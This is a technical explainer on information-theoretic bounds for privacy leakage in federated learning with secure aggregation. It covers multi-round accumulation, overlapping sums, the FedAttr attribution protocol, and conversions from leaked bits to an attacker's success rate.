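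If a unit is inactive for all the other clients' examples, nothing masks the remaining client's values for that unit. For example, if a unit responds to one example in 10,000 and 20 clients use batches of 32, the other 19 clients all leave it inactive 94% of the time. Rare words in a language model cause the same problem even without ReLU units. For a unit that responds to half of all examples, the chance that the other clients all leave it inactive is negligible, but any positive chance makes the mutual information infinite if the server sees real numbers to unlimited precision. The theorem therefore does not apply when there is non-smoothness of this kind, although the practical harm ranges from negligible to severe.

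### The shape of the distribution

The theorem offers two ways to control the deficit. The first requires the whitened coordinates to be independent and have finite fourth moments. Whitening alone only makes them uncorrelated. They remain dependent if, for example, the whole gradient is larger for examples that the model gets wrong.

Elkordy and colleagues support this condition by citing two models of training noise, one Gaussian and one with independent $\alpha$-stable components. The Gaussian model satisfies the condition. The $\alpha$-stable model violates the theorem's conditions when $\alpha<2$, because the components are then heavy-tailed with infinite variance, so the vector cannot be whitened and has no finite fourth moment.

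The alternative is a uniformly log-concave density, meaning that the negative logarithm of the density has curvature of at least some $\sigma>0$ in every direction. Such a density falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian, which rules out an exponential distribution. The definition as printed by Elkordy and colleagues sets the minimum curvature to 1, which only Gaussians satisfy when the vector is whitened. The intended condition is the one in the theorem they rely on, from *The CLT in high dimensions* (Eldan, Mikulincer and Zhai, 2018), where $\sigma$ is the minimum curvature of the whitened density.

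Log-concavity without a minimum curvature is not enough in practice, because the bound that Eldan and colleagues prove for that case grows with the tenth power of the dimension, which is a factor of $10^{30}$ at $d^*=1{,}000$.

If neither condition holds but the updates have a density and finite variance, the exact equation from the derivation survives, and only the limit on $\Delta_{N-1}$ is missing. The entropy power inequality provides a cruder one. *Entropy power* is $e^{2h/d}$ for a vector in $d$ dimensions, and *Two remarks on generalized entropy power inequalities* (2019) recalls that the entropy power of a sum of independent vectors is at least the sum of their entropy powers. For identically distributed updates, it follows that $\Delta_{N-1}\le\Delta_1$, and therefore

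$$I(X_i;S_N)\le\frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}+\Delta_1,$$

where $\Delta_1$ is the deficit of a single client's update. This bound has no unknown constant and allows dependent coordinates. Its weakness is that $\Delta_1$ does not shrink as clients are added. If each whitened coordinate of an update is independent and uniformly distributed, $\Delta_1$ is 0.18 nats per dimension, 35 times the masking term for 100 clients. Dependence between coordinates therefore loosens the provable bound without voiding it.

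### Constants without values

Elkordy and colleagues never give $C$ a numerical value. For independent coordinates, $C$ comes from the theorem of Bobkov and colleagues, where the constant is $e^{c(D+1)}$ times the fourth moment, $D$ is the entropy deficit of a single variable, and $c$ is an unspecified absolute constant. The theorem therefore proves that the correction shrinks in proportion to $1/((N-1)B)$, but not that it is small for any particular number of clients.

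A large-sample approximation is more encouraging. Bobkov and colleagues cite their earlier result that the deficit of a sum of $n$ variables with unit variance is close to $(\mathbb{E}X^3)^2/(12n)$. With 100 clients, batches of 32, and coordinates as skewed as an exponential distribution, this gives about 0.0001 nats per dimension, or 2% of the masking term. This supports ignoring the correction in a rough estimate, but not in a guaranteed bound, because the approximation's accuracy is unknown.

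For uniformly log-concave gradients, the constant $C$ has an explicit formula that depends on $\sigma$ and the entropy of the whitened gradient. For any value of that entropy, $C$ is at least $2(\sigma-\log\sigma)/\sigma^4$. The table shows the resulting values for 100 clients with batches of 32, where the masking term is 0.0050 nats per dimension.

| Minimum curvature $\sigma$ | Smallest possible $C$ | Correction, nats per dimension |
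|---|---|---|
| 1 (Gaussian) | 2 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 48,000 | 15 |

Even for exact Gaussians, where the true correction is zero, the formula adds 13% to the bound. At $\sigma=0.5$, the correction is more than twice the masking term. At $\sigma=0.1$, the bound is too loose to be useful. With a large constant, the theorem cannot rule out large leakage, even though the true leakage may be small. A claim of "at most 7.2 bits" for 100 clients therefore needs either the Gaussian assumption or a separate limit on the deficit.

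### Why effective dimension matters

The bound depends on $d^*$ rather than on the number of parameters because the sum reveals nothing in directions where updates never vary. Someone who knows the current model can already predict the sum in those directions.

One of the models that Elkordy and colleagues test is a linear classifier for handwritten digits with 7,850 parameters, 785 for each of the ten digits. With the usual softmax output and cross-entropy loss, the gradients for the ten digits always add up to zero, so any nine determine the tenth and $d^*$ is at most 7,065. Each pixel that is black in all possible images lowers this limit by another nine.

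The rank counts every direction that varies, however little. In the Gaussian formula, a direction with a variance of one trillionth leaks as much as one with a variance of 1, because the client's contribution and its mask shrink together and the server is assumed to see the sum exactly. Differential privacy guarantees are more sensitive to low-variance directions. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024), the bound on $\epsilon$ depends on the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue of the sum's covariance matrix, so a direction with almost no variation makes the bound very large.

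### What measurements show for large models

Studies of large models usually report an effective rank, the number of directions that account for some share of the variation, such as 90% or 95%. Unlike $d^*$, the effective rank leaves out the many directions that make up the remainder, so using it in the formula gives a figure that is too low for a server that sees the exact sum. Rounding can hide some of the smallest directions, but an analysis that relies on this must include the rounding.

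Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, measured the effective rank of gradients in language models. It was 2 to 8 in a transformer with about 500,000 parameters, and 3 to 8 for LoRA adapters (small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model) on DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, the estimates ranged from single digits to the low teens.

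But gradients from a few dozen batches can span at most a few dozen directions. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko therefore repeated the estimate with each gradient replaced by a random vector of the same length. For part of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the real gradients had a clearly lower rank than the random vectors. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the two ranks were almost the same, so the apparent low rank could be an effect of the small sample. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also did not subtract the average gradient before computing the covariance, which can make the rank look lower because a large average dominates the result but doesn't help mask a client.

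*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), a study of the privacy of models' internal activations, reports gradient covariances with effective ranks of about 96 to 107 for three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each estimate uses only 200 text samples and, according to the study, does not represent the rank in the wider population.

*Optimal low-rank stochastic gradient estimation for LLM training* (2026) cites a finding that the gradient of a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix in a transformer typically has only about 10 dominant eigenvalues. This finding does not limit $d^*$ to 10, because the low-rank gradients of different examples can point in different directions. Random rank-1 matrices of this size can together vary in all 1,048,576 directions.

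*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that the number of components needed depends heavily on the cutoff. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, fewer than 1,000 components reproduce 70% of the gradient with respect to the output scores. Reproducing 99.9% takes up to 30,000 components for a batch of 500,000 tokens, and this number grows with batch size.

None of these measurements gives a large-model value of $d^*$ that could support a privacy claim. The number of parameters that clients train is a safe upper limit on $d^*$. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has 32,768 parameters. With 100 clients and Gaussian updates, the sum reveals at most 238 bits per round about a client's update to that adapter. If clients train the full matrix instead, the bound rises to 7,602 bits.

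## Extend the bound to many rounds and overlapping sums

The single-sum bound covers one round, but training usually takes many, and the server keeps every sum. The chain rule gives the total leakage about a secret $X$ from releases $Y_1,\dots,Y_T$:

$$I(X;Y_1,\dots,Y_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(X;Y_t\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1}).$$

If each term on the right is at most $b_t$, the total is at most $b_1+\dots+b_T$. At 238 bits per round, the figure for the LoRA adapter with 100 clients, fifty rounds would reveal at most 11,900 bits. This requires each bound to hold for an observer who already has all the earlier releases. Cuff and Yu prove the same rule for MI-DP, allowing a release to depend on earlier ones provided that its bound holds given them.

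### Fresh noise and reused noise

Most bounds concern a single release to an observer who has seen nothing else. An identity that Liu and Li (2026), in *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, use shows when such bounds can be added:

$$I(X;Y_2\mid Y_1)=I(X;Y_2)-I(Y_1;Y_2)+I(Y_1;Y_2\mid X).$$

The second term removes what the two releases have in common. The third measures how much they still depend on each other given $X$, as they do if they share noise or other people's data. If the releases are independent given $X$, the third term is zero and the joint leakage is at most the sum of the separate leakages. For example, a person who holds a uniformly random bit and reports it correctly with probability 3/4 reveals 0.189 bits. Two such reports of the same bit with independent errors reveal 0.332 bits, slightly less than twice as much.

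Reusing noise can make the third term as large as the secret's entropy. Cuff and Yu's example is the one-time pad, a cipher that adds a random key to a message. Suppose the secret is a digit from 0 to 9, all equally likely. The first release is the secret plus a random digit, modulo 10, and the second is the random digit. If the secret is 7 and the random digit is 5, the releases are 2 and 5. Each release alone is uniformly random whatever the secret is, so each satisfies MI-DP with a cap of zero. Subtracting 5 from 2 modulo 10 gives 7, so together they reveal all 3.32 bits of the secret.

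If the noise in each release is independent, the total leakage is at most the sum of the MI-DP caps, even when the releases draw on the same people's data. The MI-DP definition assumes an observer who already knows everyone else's data, so those data cannot link the releases. If the releases use separate groups of people, each person affects only one release, and only that release's cap applies to them. Leakage under a fixed prior has no such guarantee. When a bound relies on masking, the other clients' updates serve as the noise, so the noise is not independent between two sums that contain the same updates.

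Secure aggregation protocols avoid the one-time-pad problem for their own cryptographic masks by drawing new ones in every round. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) argues from this that security in one round implies security over many. The servers then learn nothing beyond each round's sum, but fresh cryptographic masks do not limit what those sums reveal together.

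### The bound for many rounds

Elkordy and colleagues apply the chain rule to FedSGD. By the data-processing inequality, each round leaks at most as much about a client's dataset as about its update, which the single-sum theorem bounds. The total is therefore at most

$$T\left[\frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}+\frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B}\right]$$

nats after $T$ rounds with $N$ clients and batches of $B$ examples.

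The proof requires the clients' updates in each round to be independent given all earlier sums. This is true if every round uses new examples. It can fail if clients reuse their data, because the earlier sums make those data dependent. For example, if the server knows that two clients' numbers add up to 3, either number determines the other.

Suppose two clients each hold one number from a standard Gaussian distribution. The server first collects the sum of the numbers to estimate the mean, then the sum of their squares to estimate the variance. Alone, the first sum reveals 0.347 nats about a client's number and the second reveals 0.909. Together they reveal both numbers, though not who holds which. If the sum is 3 and the sum of squares is 5, the numbers must be 1 and 2. The joint leakage is infinite because the server has narrowed a continuous range down to two values. With more clients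 the server needs more sums, but the sums of the first $N$ powers always determine the numbers of $N$ clients up to order.

The proof therefore covers only a single pass through the data. In Elkordy and colleagues' experiments, each of 50 clients holds 1,200 images of handwritten digits, enough for 37 rounds with batches of 32 before any image is reused. They attribute the growth in leakage to repeated exposure of the same data, which their proof does not cover.

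Even where the bound holds, it becomes useless after enough rounds, because no release can reveal more than the entropy of the dataset. Elkordy and colleagues estimate this entropy at 567 bits per image, or 680,400 bits for 1,200 images. For their linear model with 50 clients, the masking term can add 103 bits per round, and at that rate its total exceeds the dataset's entropy after about 6,600 rounds.

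Estimates of the actual leakage also grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. FedSGD leaked less per round than FedAvg but needed more rounds. By the time the models reached 85% accuracy on the digits, FedSGD had leaked 0.11% of the dataset's entropy and FedAvg 0.058%. A comparison of training methods should therefore count the total leakage up to a given accuracy.

### Sampling clients

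If the server picks a fraction $q$ of the clients at random in each round, a client takes part in $qT$ of the $T$ rounds on average. Elkordy and colleagues give this number as $q$, without the factor $T$, which would mean that the average client takes part in less than one round however long training lasts.

Sampling also leaves only $qN$ clients to mask one another. For Gaussian updates, the expected total is

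$$qT\cdot\frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{qN}{qN-1}\;\approx\;\frac{T\,d^*}{2N},$$

so the sampled fraction almost cancels. With 1,000 clients and 500 rounds, the bound is 0.2501 nats per dimension if everyone takes part and 0.2513 if 100 clients do. Sampling saves communication but does not lower this bound.

Some clients also take part more often than the average. In this example, the average is 50 rounds per client, but the server will probably pick at least one of the 1,000 clients about 70 times. A guarantee that holds for every client therefore requires a cap on the number of rounds each client can join.

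The formula counts no leakage for rounds that a client misses, which is correct if all clients use fresh data in each round. If they reuse their data, a sum without the client can reveal part of what masked the client's contribution in another round.

### Overlapping sums of the same updates

*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) shows that a server can sometimes recover individual updates by combining sums from different rounds. Suppose three clients' updates are 4, 7 and 9 in every round, and a different pair takes part in each of three rounds. The server sees the sums 11, 16 and 13. Adding 11 and 13, subtracting 16 and halving the result gives 4, the first client's update. The server can recover the other two updates in the same way.

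Updates stay nearly the same when training has almost converged or the server sends the same model twice. For updates that do not change at all, So and colleagues prove that randomly selecting a constant fraction of $N$ clients each round exposes every update after $N$ rounds, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially with $N$.

Masking weakens well before that point. Suppose the server sees $r$ linearly independent sums of the same $N$ independent Gaussian updates, where the sums may give clients different weights. The sums then explain some share $h_i$ of the variance of client $i$'s update, and the leakage about that update is $-\frac{d^*}{2}\log(1-h_i)$. The shares of all clients add up to $r$. Because $-\log(1-h)$ is convex, the average leakage is lowest when every share equals $r/N$. It is therefore at least

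$$\frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-r}.$$

For $r=1$, this is the familiar masking term. With ten clients, the minimum average is 0.053 nats per dimension for one sum, 0.347 for five, 1.151 for nine and infinite for ten.

As a remedy, So and colleagues divide the clients into fixed groups whose members always take part together. The server can then recover at most the sum for each group. With groups of five and Gaussian updates that never change, the leakage is 0.112 nats per dimension, however many rounds there are. Larger groups give more protection but reduce the average number of clients that can take part in a round, which slows training. In experiments on two image datasets, the final accuracy was almost the same as with random selection.

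They add that the protection becomes stronger if the updates change between rounds, because the server then has more unknowns to solve for. This is true for recovering the updates by linear algebra, but not necessarily for learning about the underlying data. In the example of the mean and the variance, a client's update changes from its number to the square of that number. If the update had stayed the same, the second sum would have revealed nothing new.

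### FedAttr: estimating one client's update

Overlapping sums can also be deliberate. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) uses them to identify which clients fine-tuned a shared language model on text their licence did not allow them to use. The text's owner first watermarks it, either by rephrasing it with a model that favours a secret list of words or by inserting invented facts. A model trained on the text picks up the watermark, so testing the shared model can show that someone used the text, but not who did.

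FedAttr estimates each client's update separately. In the paper's notation, $K$ is the number of clients and $N$ is the number of other clients in each subset. For a target client $i$, the server draws $M$ random subsets $U_1,\dots,U_M$ that contain $i$ and $N$ others, and $M$ random subsets $V_1,\dots,V_M$ that contain $N$ clients but not $i$. Secure aggregation gives it the sum $S(W)$ of the updates in each subset $W$. The estimate is the difference between two averages:

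$$\hat X_i=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}S(U_m)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}S(V_m)=X_i+\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_j X_j.$$

The masking coefficient $\alpha_j$ is the fraction of the $U$ subsets that contain client $j$ minus the fraction of the $V$ subsets that do. It is as likely to be positive as negative, so the other clients' updates cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased. In any one draw, the part that does not cancel masks the target.

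The owner of the text then measures the shared model's watermark score with and without the estimated update and takes the difference. The subtraction is needed because the shared model has already absorbed some of the watermark from earlier rounds. When Zhang and colleagues scored the clients' true updates without subtracting this baseline, they wrongly flagged at least 57% of the innocent clients. To combine $T$ rounds, the owner adds up the score differences, divides by $\sqrt T$ and flags a client if the result exceeds 4.

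In the main experiment, ten clients fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for five rounds, and three of them had training data that was 20% watermarked text. With $N=5$ and $M=5$, FedAttr flagged exactly those three clients for both kinds of watermark and two ways of combining the updates, with three random seeds each. Accuracy fell when the clients' data were very different. In one such setting, FedAttr found only 67% of the clients with watermarked text after five rounds, but all of them after ten.

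### The leakage bound for one estimate

Given the subsets, the covariance of the mask $\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_jX_j$ is $c$ times that of a single update, where $c=\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_j^2$. For independent Gaussian updates, the leakage is exactly $\frac{d^*}{2}\log(1+1/c)$. If every other client appears equally often in the $U$ and $V$ subsets, $c$ is zero and the estimate equals the client's update.

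To rule this out, the server checks the subsets before it requests any sums. It draws new ones unless

$$c\ge aN,\qquad \frac{c^2}{\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_j^4}\ge aN\qquad\text{and}\qquad N<K-1,$$

where $a=\left(1-\frac{N}{K-1}\right)/M$. The threshold $aN$ is half the average value of $c$. The second condition limits how much of the mask can come from a few clients. It follows from the first, because no coefficient is larger than 1 in absolute value. The third excludes the case in which each $U$ contains everyone and each $V$ contains everyone except the target. In simulations of the main setting, about 87% of draws passed.

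For subsets that pass, Zhang and colleagues adapt the single-sum proof to weighted sums and obtain

$$I(X_i;\hat X_i)\le\frac{d^*}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{1}{aN}\right)+\frac{C\,d^*}{aN},$$

given the subsets and the current model. They write that without the check the bound would still hold on average over the random subsets. It would not, because $c$ would be zero with positive probability and the average leakage about a real-valued update would be infinite.

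They describe the bound as shrinking in proportion to $1/N$, but it guarantees little protection at the values used in the experiments. With ten clients, $N=5$ and $M=5$, $aN$ is 0.44, so the bound allows for a mask with less than half the variance of the update it hides. The first term alone is 0.59 nats per dimension per round, 11 times the figure for a single sum of all ten clients. The clients train 24.1 million parameters, and if the updates vary in that many directions, the first term comes to 14.2 million nats, or about 2.6 megabytes, per client per round. The second term adds $2.25\,C$ nats per dimension, and $C$ again has no numerical value.

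A larger $N$ does not always help, because $a$ falls as $N$ grows. With ten clients, $aN$ is highest at $N=4$ and $N=5$ and equally low at $N=1$ and $N=8$, where the first term is 0.95 nats per dimension. Zhang and colleagues found the strongest watermark signals at $N=1$ and $N=8$ and the weakest at $N=5$. They conclude that one can choose $N$ for privacy without losing accuracy, and FedAttr identified the right clients at every $N$ they tried. But the mask that hides the update also adds noise to the score, so a stronger signal comes with more leakage.

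The number of subsets involves the same trade-off. The table combines their scores for different values of $M$ with the first term of the bound, for ten clients and $N=5$.

| $M$ | $aN$ | First term, nats per dimension | Mean score, watermarked clients | Mean score, other clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.32 | 11.2 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 12.4 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 14.1 | 0.6 |
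| 10 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 1.15 | 14.9 | 0.1 |

At $M=2$, where the bound is lowest, FedAttr wrongly flagged 29% of the innocent clients.

### What the server and the text owner can compute

The theorem covers one estimate for one client, but FedAttr releases much more. The following calculations are not in the paper, but they need only linear algebra.

In each round of the main experiment, the server requests ten sums for each of ten clients, so it sees 100 sums of the same ten unknown updates. Half of these sums cover six clients and half cover five. A random subset of five lies inside a given subset of six with probability 1/42, so about 60 of the 2,500 possible pairs of a six-client sum and a five-client sum differ by exactly one client. Subtracting the five-client sum from the six-client sum in such a pair gives that client's update exactly. The server can also recover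 all ten updates by solving any ten independent equations from these sums.

The acceptance test does not prevent this, because it checks the coefficients in each averaged estimate, while the server sees the sums before averaging them. A minimum subset size does not help either, because both sums in a pair can meet it.

The owner of the text receives only the ten estimates, but these are ten equations in the same ten unknowns. A version with three clients shows the problem. Suppose the updates are 4, 7 and 9, and the estimates are

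$$\hat X_1=X_1+\tfrac12X_2-\tfrac12X_3,\quad \hat X_2=X_2+\tfrac12X_3-\tfrac12X_1,\quad \hat X_3=X_3+\tfrac12X_1-\tfrac12X_2.$$

The owner receives 3, 9.5 and 7.5. Each estimate passes the acceptance test for $N=1$ and $M=2$, but $(5\hat X_1-\hat X_2+3\hat X_3)/7$ is exactly 4, the first client's update. With ten clients, an owner who knows the subsets can recover that client's update the same way unless the ten equations are linearly dependent, which is rare with random coefficients.

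So FedAttr, as described, does not preserve secure aggregation's protection against an honest-but-curious server. The leakage is infinite for real-valued updates and equals all the information in the updates if they are rounded.

A modified protocol could avoid this by estimating only one client's update per round. Each client would multiply its update by its coefficient before a single secure aggregation, so the server would see the estimate but none of the subset sums. The server would still need the ordinary sum of all ten updates to train the model. For Gaussian updates with $c=0.44$, the estimate and the ordinary sum together would reveal 0.61 nats per dimension about the target, compared with 0.59 for the estimate alone. But testing all ten clients five times each would take 50 rounds instead of five.

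Adding up the bounds for each round would need a further argument. The chain rule requires conditioning on the earlier estimates, but Zhang and colleagues' theorem conditions only on the current model and the earlier choices of subsets. Their clients also go through the same data twice in every round, so the updates in later rounds reuse earlier examples.

### Releases by several organisations

Leakage also accumulates when separate organisations publish information about the same person. Liu and Li study an attacker who wants to identify one target among $n$ people. Each of $k$ organisations holds one bit about every person, such as whether a hospital treated them for a certain disease, and the attacker knows all of these bits. Each organisation publishes the target's bit with random errors, without naming the target. If the outputs are independent given the target's identity, and each alone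 reveals $I_1$ nats about that identity, together they reveal at most $kI_1$ nats.

Identifying one of $n$ equally likely people takes $\ln n$ nats of information, so the attacker cannot succeed reliably with far fewer than $\ln n/I_1$ organisations. Suppose each organisation satisfies DP with $\epsilon=1$ by publishing the true bit 73% of the time. Then $I_1$ is about 0.11 nats, and the threshold $\ln n/I_1$ for 500 people is 56 organisations. In Liu and Li's simulations, the attacker identified the target half the time at about 1.5 times the threshold, which is 84 organisations here. Liu and Li also prove that the best attack succeeds with high probability with somewhat more than 107 organisations.

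Few people have records at 56 organisations, but in this model one organisation that publishes 56 different bits reveals as much as 56 organisations that publish one bit each. A large population offers little extra protection, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the population's size and is about 125 for a million people. The model favours the attacker by assuming that they already know everyone's true bits.

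Adding up the separate leakages can also give too low a total. In another of Liu and Li's examples, one organisation holds a random bit, and a second holds the same bit if the secret is 0 and the opposite bit if the secret is 1. Both publish their bits with independent errors at $\epsilon=1$. Each output alone reveals nothing about the secret, so each organisation would measure zero leakage from its own release, but together the outputs reveal 0.033 bits. This is a noisy one-time pad, and the organisations' data link the releases even though the errors are independent.

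Liu and Li prove that, in their identification model, independent random errors at each organisation cannot protect the target once there are enough releases. They sketch a remedy in which the organisations securely count the releases about each person and add more noise as the count approaches the threshold. They leave its security analysis to future work.

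## Translate bits into an attacker's chance of success

When 100 clients send Gaussian updates that vary in 1,000 directions, one sum of the updates reveals 5.0 nats (7.2 bits) about each update. How much this helps an attacker depends on the attacker's task. Every conversion from bits to a chance of success starts from the data-processing inequality. The attacker computes a guess from the release, so the guess carries at most as much information about the secret as the release does.

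### The general conversion

Let $b$ be the leakage bound in nats, $p_0$ the best success rate an attacker can reach without the release, and $p$ the success rate with it. "Success" can mean anything the attacker can get right or wrong, such as naming a record exactly or coming within some distance of it. Define the divergence between two success rates as

$$d(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

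If the release helps at all, then

$$d(p\,\|\,p_0)\le b.$$

The proof compares the attacker's guess with the real secret and then with an independent draw from the same prior. The guess succeeds with probability $p$ against the real secret and with some probability $q\le p_0$ against the new draw, because it has nothing to do with that draw. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of secret and guess and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Reducing each pair to "success" or "failure" cannot increase a divergence, so $d(p\,\|\,q)\le b$. Since $q\le p_0\le p$, replacing $q$ with $p_0$ cannot increase the left side.

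*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2023) proves this inequality for any success criterion and uses it in a method for adding noise to meet a leakage budget. In one of the paper's examples, a record is equally likely to be any of 100 values, and one nat of leakage can raise the attacker's chance of identifying it from 1% to at most 36%. If the attacker has other knowledge, such as some of the other clients' updates, both $b$ and $p_0$ have to be computed given that knowledge.

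The number of heads in three fair coin tosses reveals 0.311 bits, or 0.216 nats, about each toss. The inequality therefore limits an observer's accuracy in guessing any one toss to at most 81.6%. The best strategy, guessing heads if there were 2 or 3 heads and tails otherwise, is right 75% of the time.

It is tempting to think that one bit can at most double a small chance of success, since one bit halves a list of candidates. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, the inequality allows far more. Three releases that each leak exactly one bit show the range:

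| Release | Chance of naming the secret |
|---|---|
| States which half of the list contains the secret | 0.2% |
| Names the secret 10.0% of the time and is otherwise blank | 10.1% |
| Names the secret 16.5% of the time and otherwise a random wrong candidate | 16.5% |

The last release reaches the cap. The middle one has a lower success rate but may do more harm, because the attacker knows when the answer is right.

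### Yes/no secrets

For a secret that is equally likely to be yes or no, $p_0=1/2$. Pinsker's inequality states that $d(p\,\|\,q)\ge 2(p-q)^2$, which gives

$$p\le\frac12+\sqrt{\frac b2}.$$

A leakage of 0.01 nats therefore caps accuracy at 57.1%. Small leakages matter more than they seem to, because the attacker's maximum edge over a coin toss grows with the square root of the leakage. Halving that edge requires cutting the leakage by a factor of four, and capping accuracy at 51% requires a bound of 0.0002 nats.

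The square-root form is slightly loose and stops being useful at 0.5 nats, where it reaches 100%. Solving $d(p\,\|\,1/2)=b$ numerically gives the exact cap, which reaches 100% only at $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. At 0.25 nats, the square-root form gives 85.4%, while Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) obtain 83.78% from the exact cap in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*.

A cap on overall accuracy doesn't limit how confident the attacker can be about a particular person. Suppose half of a group took part in a study, and a release exposes 2.9% of the participants with certainty and reveals nothing else. The release leaks 0.01 nats about each person's participation. The attacker's overall accuracy is only 51.4%, well under the cap, but the attacker is always right when naming an exposed person as a participant.

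### Many candidates: Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality is the classical conversion for a secret with $M$ possible values. If an attacker who sees the release $Y$ names the secret $X$ correctly with probability $p$, then

$$H(X\mid Y)\le h_2(p)+(1-p)\ln(M-1),$$

where $h_2(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes/no variable. The proof counts what someone who has the guess still needs in order to know the secret. Whether the guess is right is worth at most $h_2(p)$ nats. If it is wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, there are $M-1$ candidates left.

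The left side is at least $H(X)-b$. When all $M$ values are equally likely, $H(X)=\ln M$, and rearranging gives $d(p\,\|\,1/M)\le b$, the same as the general conversion. A cruder version is easy to compute by hand:

$$p\le\frac{b+\ln 2}{\ln M}.$$

For one bit and 1,000 candidates it gives 20.1% instead of 16.5%. For yes/no secrets it is useless, since it gives at least 100%.

More candidates make exact identification harder, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their number. One bit of information can still raise the chance of guessing correctly among ten billion equally likely numbers to 3.7%.

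*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2022) applies Fano's inequality to private training. The attacker knows the whole training set except one attribute of one record, sees the trained model, and must guess that attribute's value. Guo et al. bound the leakage, usually from a DP guarantee, then solve Fano's inequality numerically to bound the attacker's success rate. They report this as an advantage, rescaled so that the best guess without the model scores 0 and certainty scores 1.

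In simulations with ten equally likely values and 100,000 trials per setting, the cap matched the best attack's success rate when the mechanism reported either the true value or a random one. Guo and colleagues prove that Fano's inequality is exact for this mechanism. Deriving the leakage from the DP guarantee instead of computing it directly gave looser caps.

One of their experiments used data from patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. A linear model predicts each patient's dose, and the attacker tries to infer which of three variants of a gene a patient has. The most common variant occurs in 36.7% of patients. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the model's parameters, the advantage was at most about 0.1, so an attacker could correctly name the variant at most about 43% of the time. The model's error rose only moderately. The corresponding DP parameter $\epsilon$ of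 about 2 would by itself suggest a weaker guarantee.

Because these variants are not quite equally likely, Fano's inequality and the general conversion give different caps. At zero leakage, the general conversion gives the correct value, 36.7%, while Fano's inequality gives 37.7%. At 0.05 nats, Fano's inequality gives the lower cap, 49.3% compared with 52.3%. Both caps are valid, so one can compute both and use the lower.

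In the other experiment, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on a single sentence that ended in a secret token, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,256. They used DP-SGD, a training method that clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise. They ran this 1,000 times per setting and tried to recover the token by comparing the model's predictions before and after training. At a leakage bound of 6 nats, the standard Fano inequality caps the attacker's chance of success at 62%, and a generalised version lowers the cap to close to 50%. The attack's success rate stayed well below that. Guo and colleagues suspect that much of the gap arises because they derived the leakage bound from the DP guarantee.

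They correctly conclude that a large $\epsilon$ can still protect a secret with many possible values. But one of their illustrations misleadingly equates $\epsilon=1$ for a yes/no secret with $\epsilon\approx 23$ for one with ten billion values. At those levels the leakage bound is about as large as the secret's entropy or larger, so the caps on an attacker's chance of success are equal only because neither rules out near-certain success.

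### Reconstruction error

An attacker who wants to rebuild a vector of real numbers will never get it exactly right, so the natural measure is the average squared error. For a secret $X$ with $d$ coordinates and any estimate $\hat X$ computed from the release,

$$\frac1d\,\mathbb{E}\,\|X-\hat X\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{e^{2h(X)/d}}{2\pi e}\;e^{-2b/d}.$$

The proof combines two facts. The entropy that remains after the release, $h(X\mid Y)$, is at least $h(X)-b$. It must also be small if the average squared error is small, because a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given average squared error.

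If $X$ is Gaussian with independent coordinates of variance $v$, the first factor equals $v$, so the error is at least $v\,e^{-2b/d}$. An attacker who ignores the release and guesses the mean has error $v$.

The exponent contains the leakage per coordinate, so the floor applies to the error over the whole vector, not to the error in each coordinate. Five nats reduce the error by 1% if they are spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates, but they could reveal a single coordinate to within 0.7% of its standard deviation if they are concentrated there. For an especially sensitive coordinate, such as a diagnosis, the claim needs the bound with $d=1$ or a separate leakage bound for that coordinate.

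*Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this inequality to justify limiting what each client transmits. The client adds enough Gaussian noise to its training data to keep the leakage in each local training step at or below a threshold $\kappa$, so the total after $n$ steps is at most $n\kappa$. Adding noise to the data rather than to the much longer parameter vector increased training time by 4% to 10% over training without protection, compared with 57% to 485% for DP-SGD.

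Tan and colleagues tested thresholds $\kappa$ of 50, 100, 200 and 300 nats per step over 10,000 steps, using four image datasets and four model architectures. They tried to reconstruct 30 images per dataset from gradients. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and the small network LeNet, the attack's mean squared error was 0.145 without protection, 0.334 at $\kappa=300$ and 0.717 at $\kappa=50$. Tighter thresholds also reduced the models' accuracy. Their method protected better than DP-SGD against reconstruction, while DP-SGD did comparatively better against membership inference, where the attacker only has to decide whether a record was in the training data.

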